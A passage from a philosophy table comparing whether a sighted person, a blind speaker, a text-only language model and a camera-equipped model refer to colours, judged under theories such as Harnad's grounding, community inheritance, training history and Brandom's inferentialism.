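| Relations among words and their match with the world | Close match, but relabelling remains possible | Good match for relations among colours, poor for many objects' colours | Partial match; relabelling remains possible | Adds a match with camera images; relabelling remains possible |
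| Causal links to the environment | Yes, through sight | Yes, through sighted speakers | Yes, if links through writers count | Yes, through its camera and through writers |
| Senses and movement, on Harnad's account | Yes, directly | Yes, built on words grounded through other senses | No | Only if its abilities come close to a person's |
| Inheritance from a community | Yes | Yes | Yes for Koch; no if each speaker must intend to preserve reference | As for the text-only model |
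| Shared conventions and use | Yes | Yes, as part of a practice with sighted people | Only so far as its exchanges with users involve coloured things | Yes for things that it and its users both respond to |
| Selection and training history | Yes | Yes, if learning favoured states that track colour through testimony | Probably, if training rewarded accuracy; critics say that it tracks text or beliefs | Yes for the colour of things it handles |
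| Communicative intentions | Yes | Yes | No, unless functional states count as intentions | As for the text-only model |
| Best interpretation | Yes | Yes | Yes where one reading clearly fits its behaviour best | Yes, with its actions as further evidence |
| Conscious experience | Yes, though experience may not fix the referent alone | Hard to explain, since she has no experience of red | No meaning of its own if it has no experience | As for the text-only model |
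| Inference and accountability, on Brandom's account | Yes | Yes, and she can refer challenges to sighted speakers | Inference but little accountability | Can also check by looking, but has little accountability |
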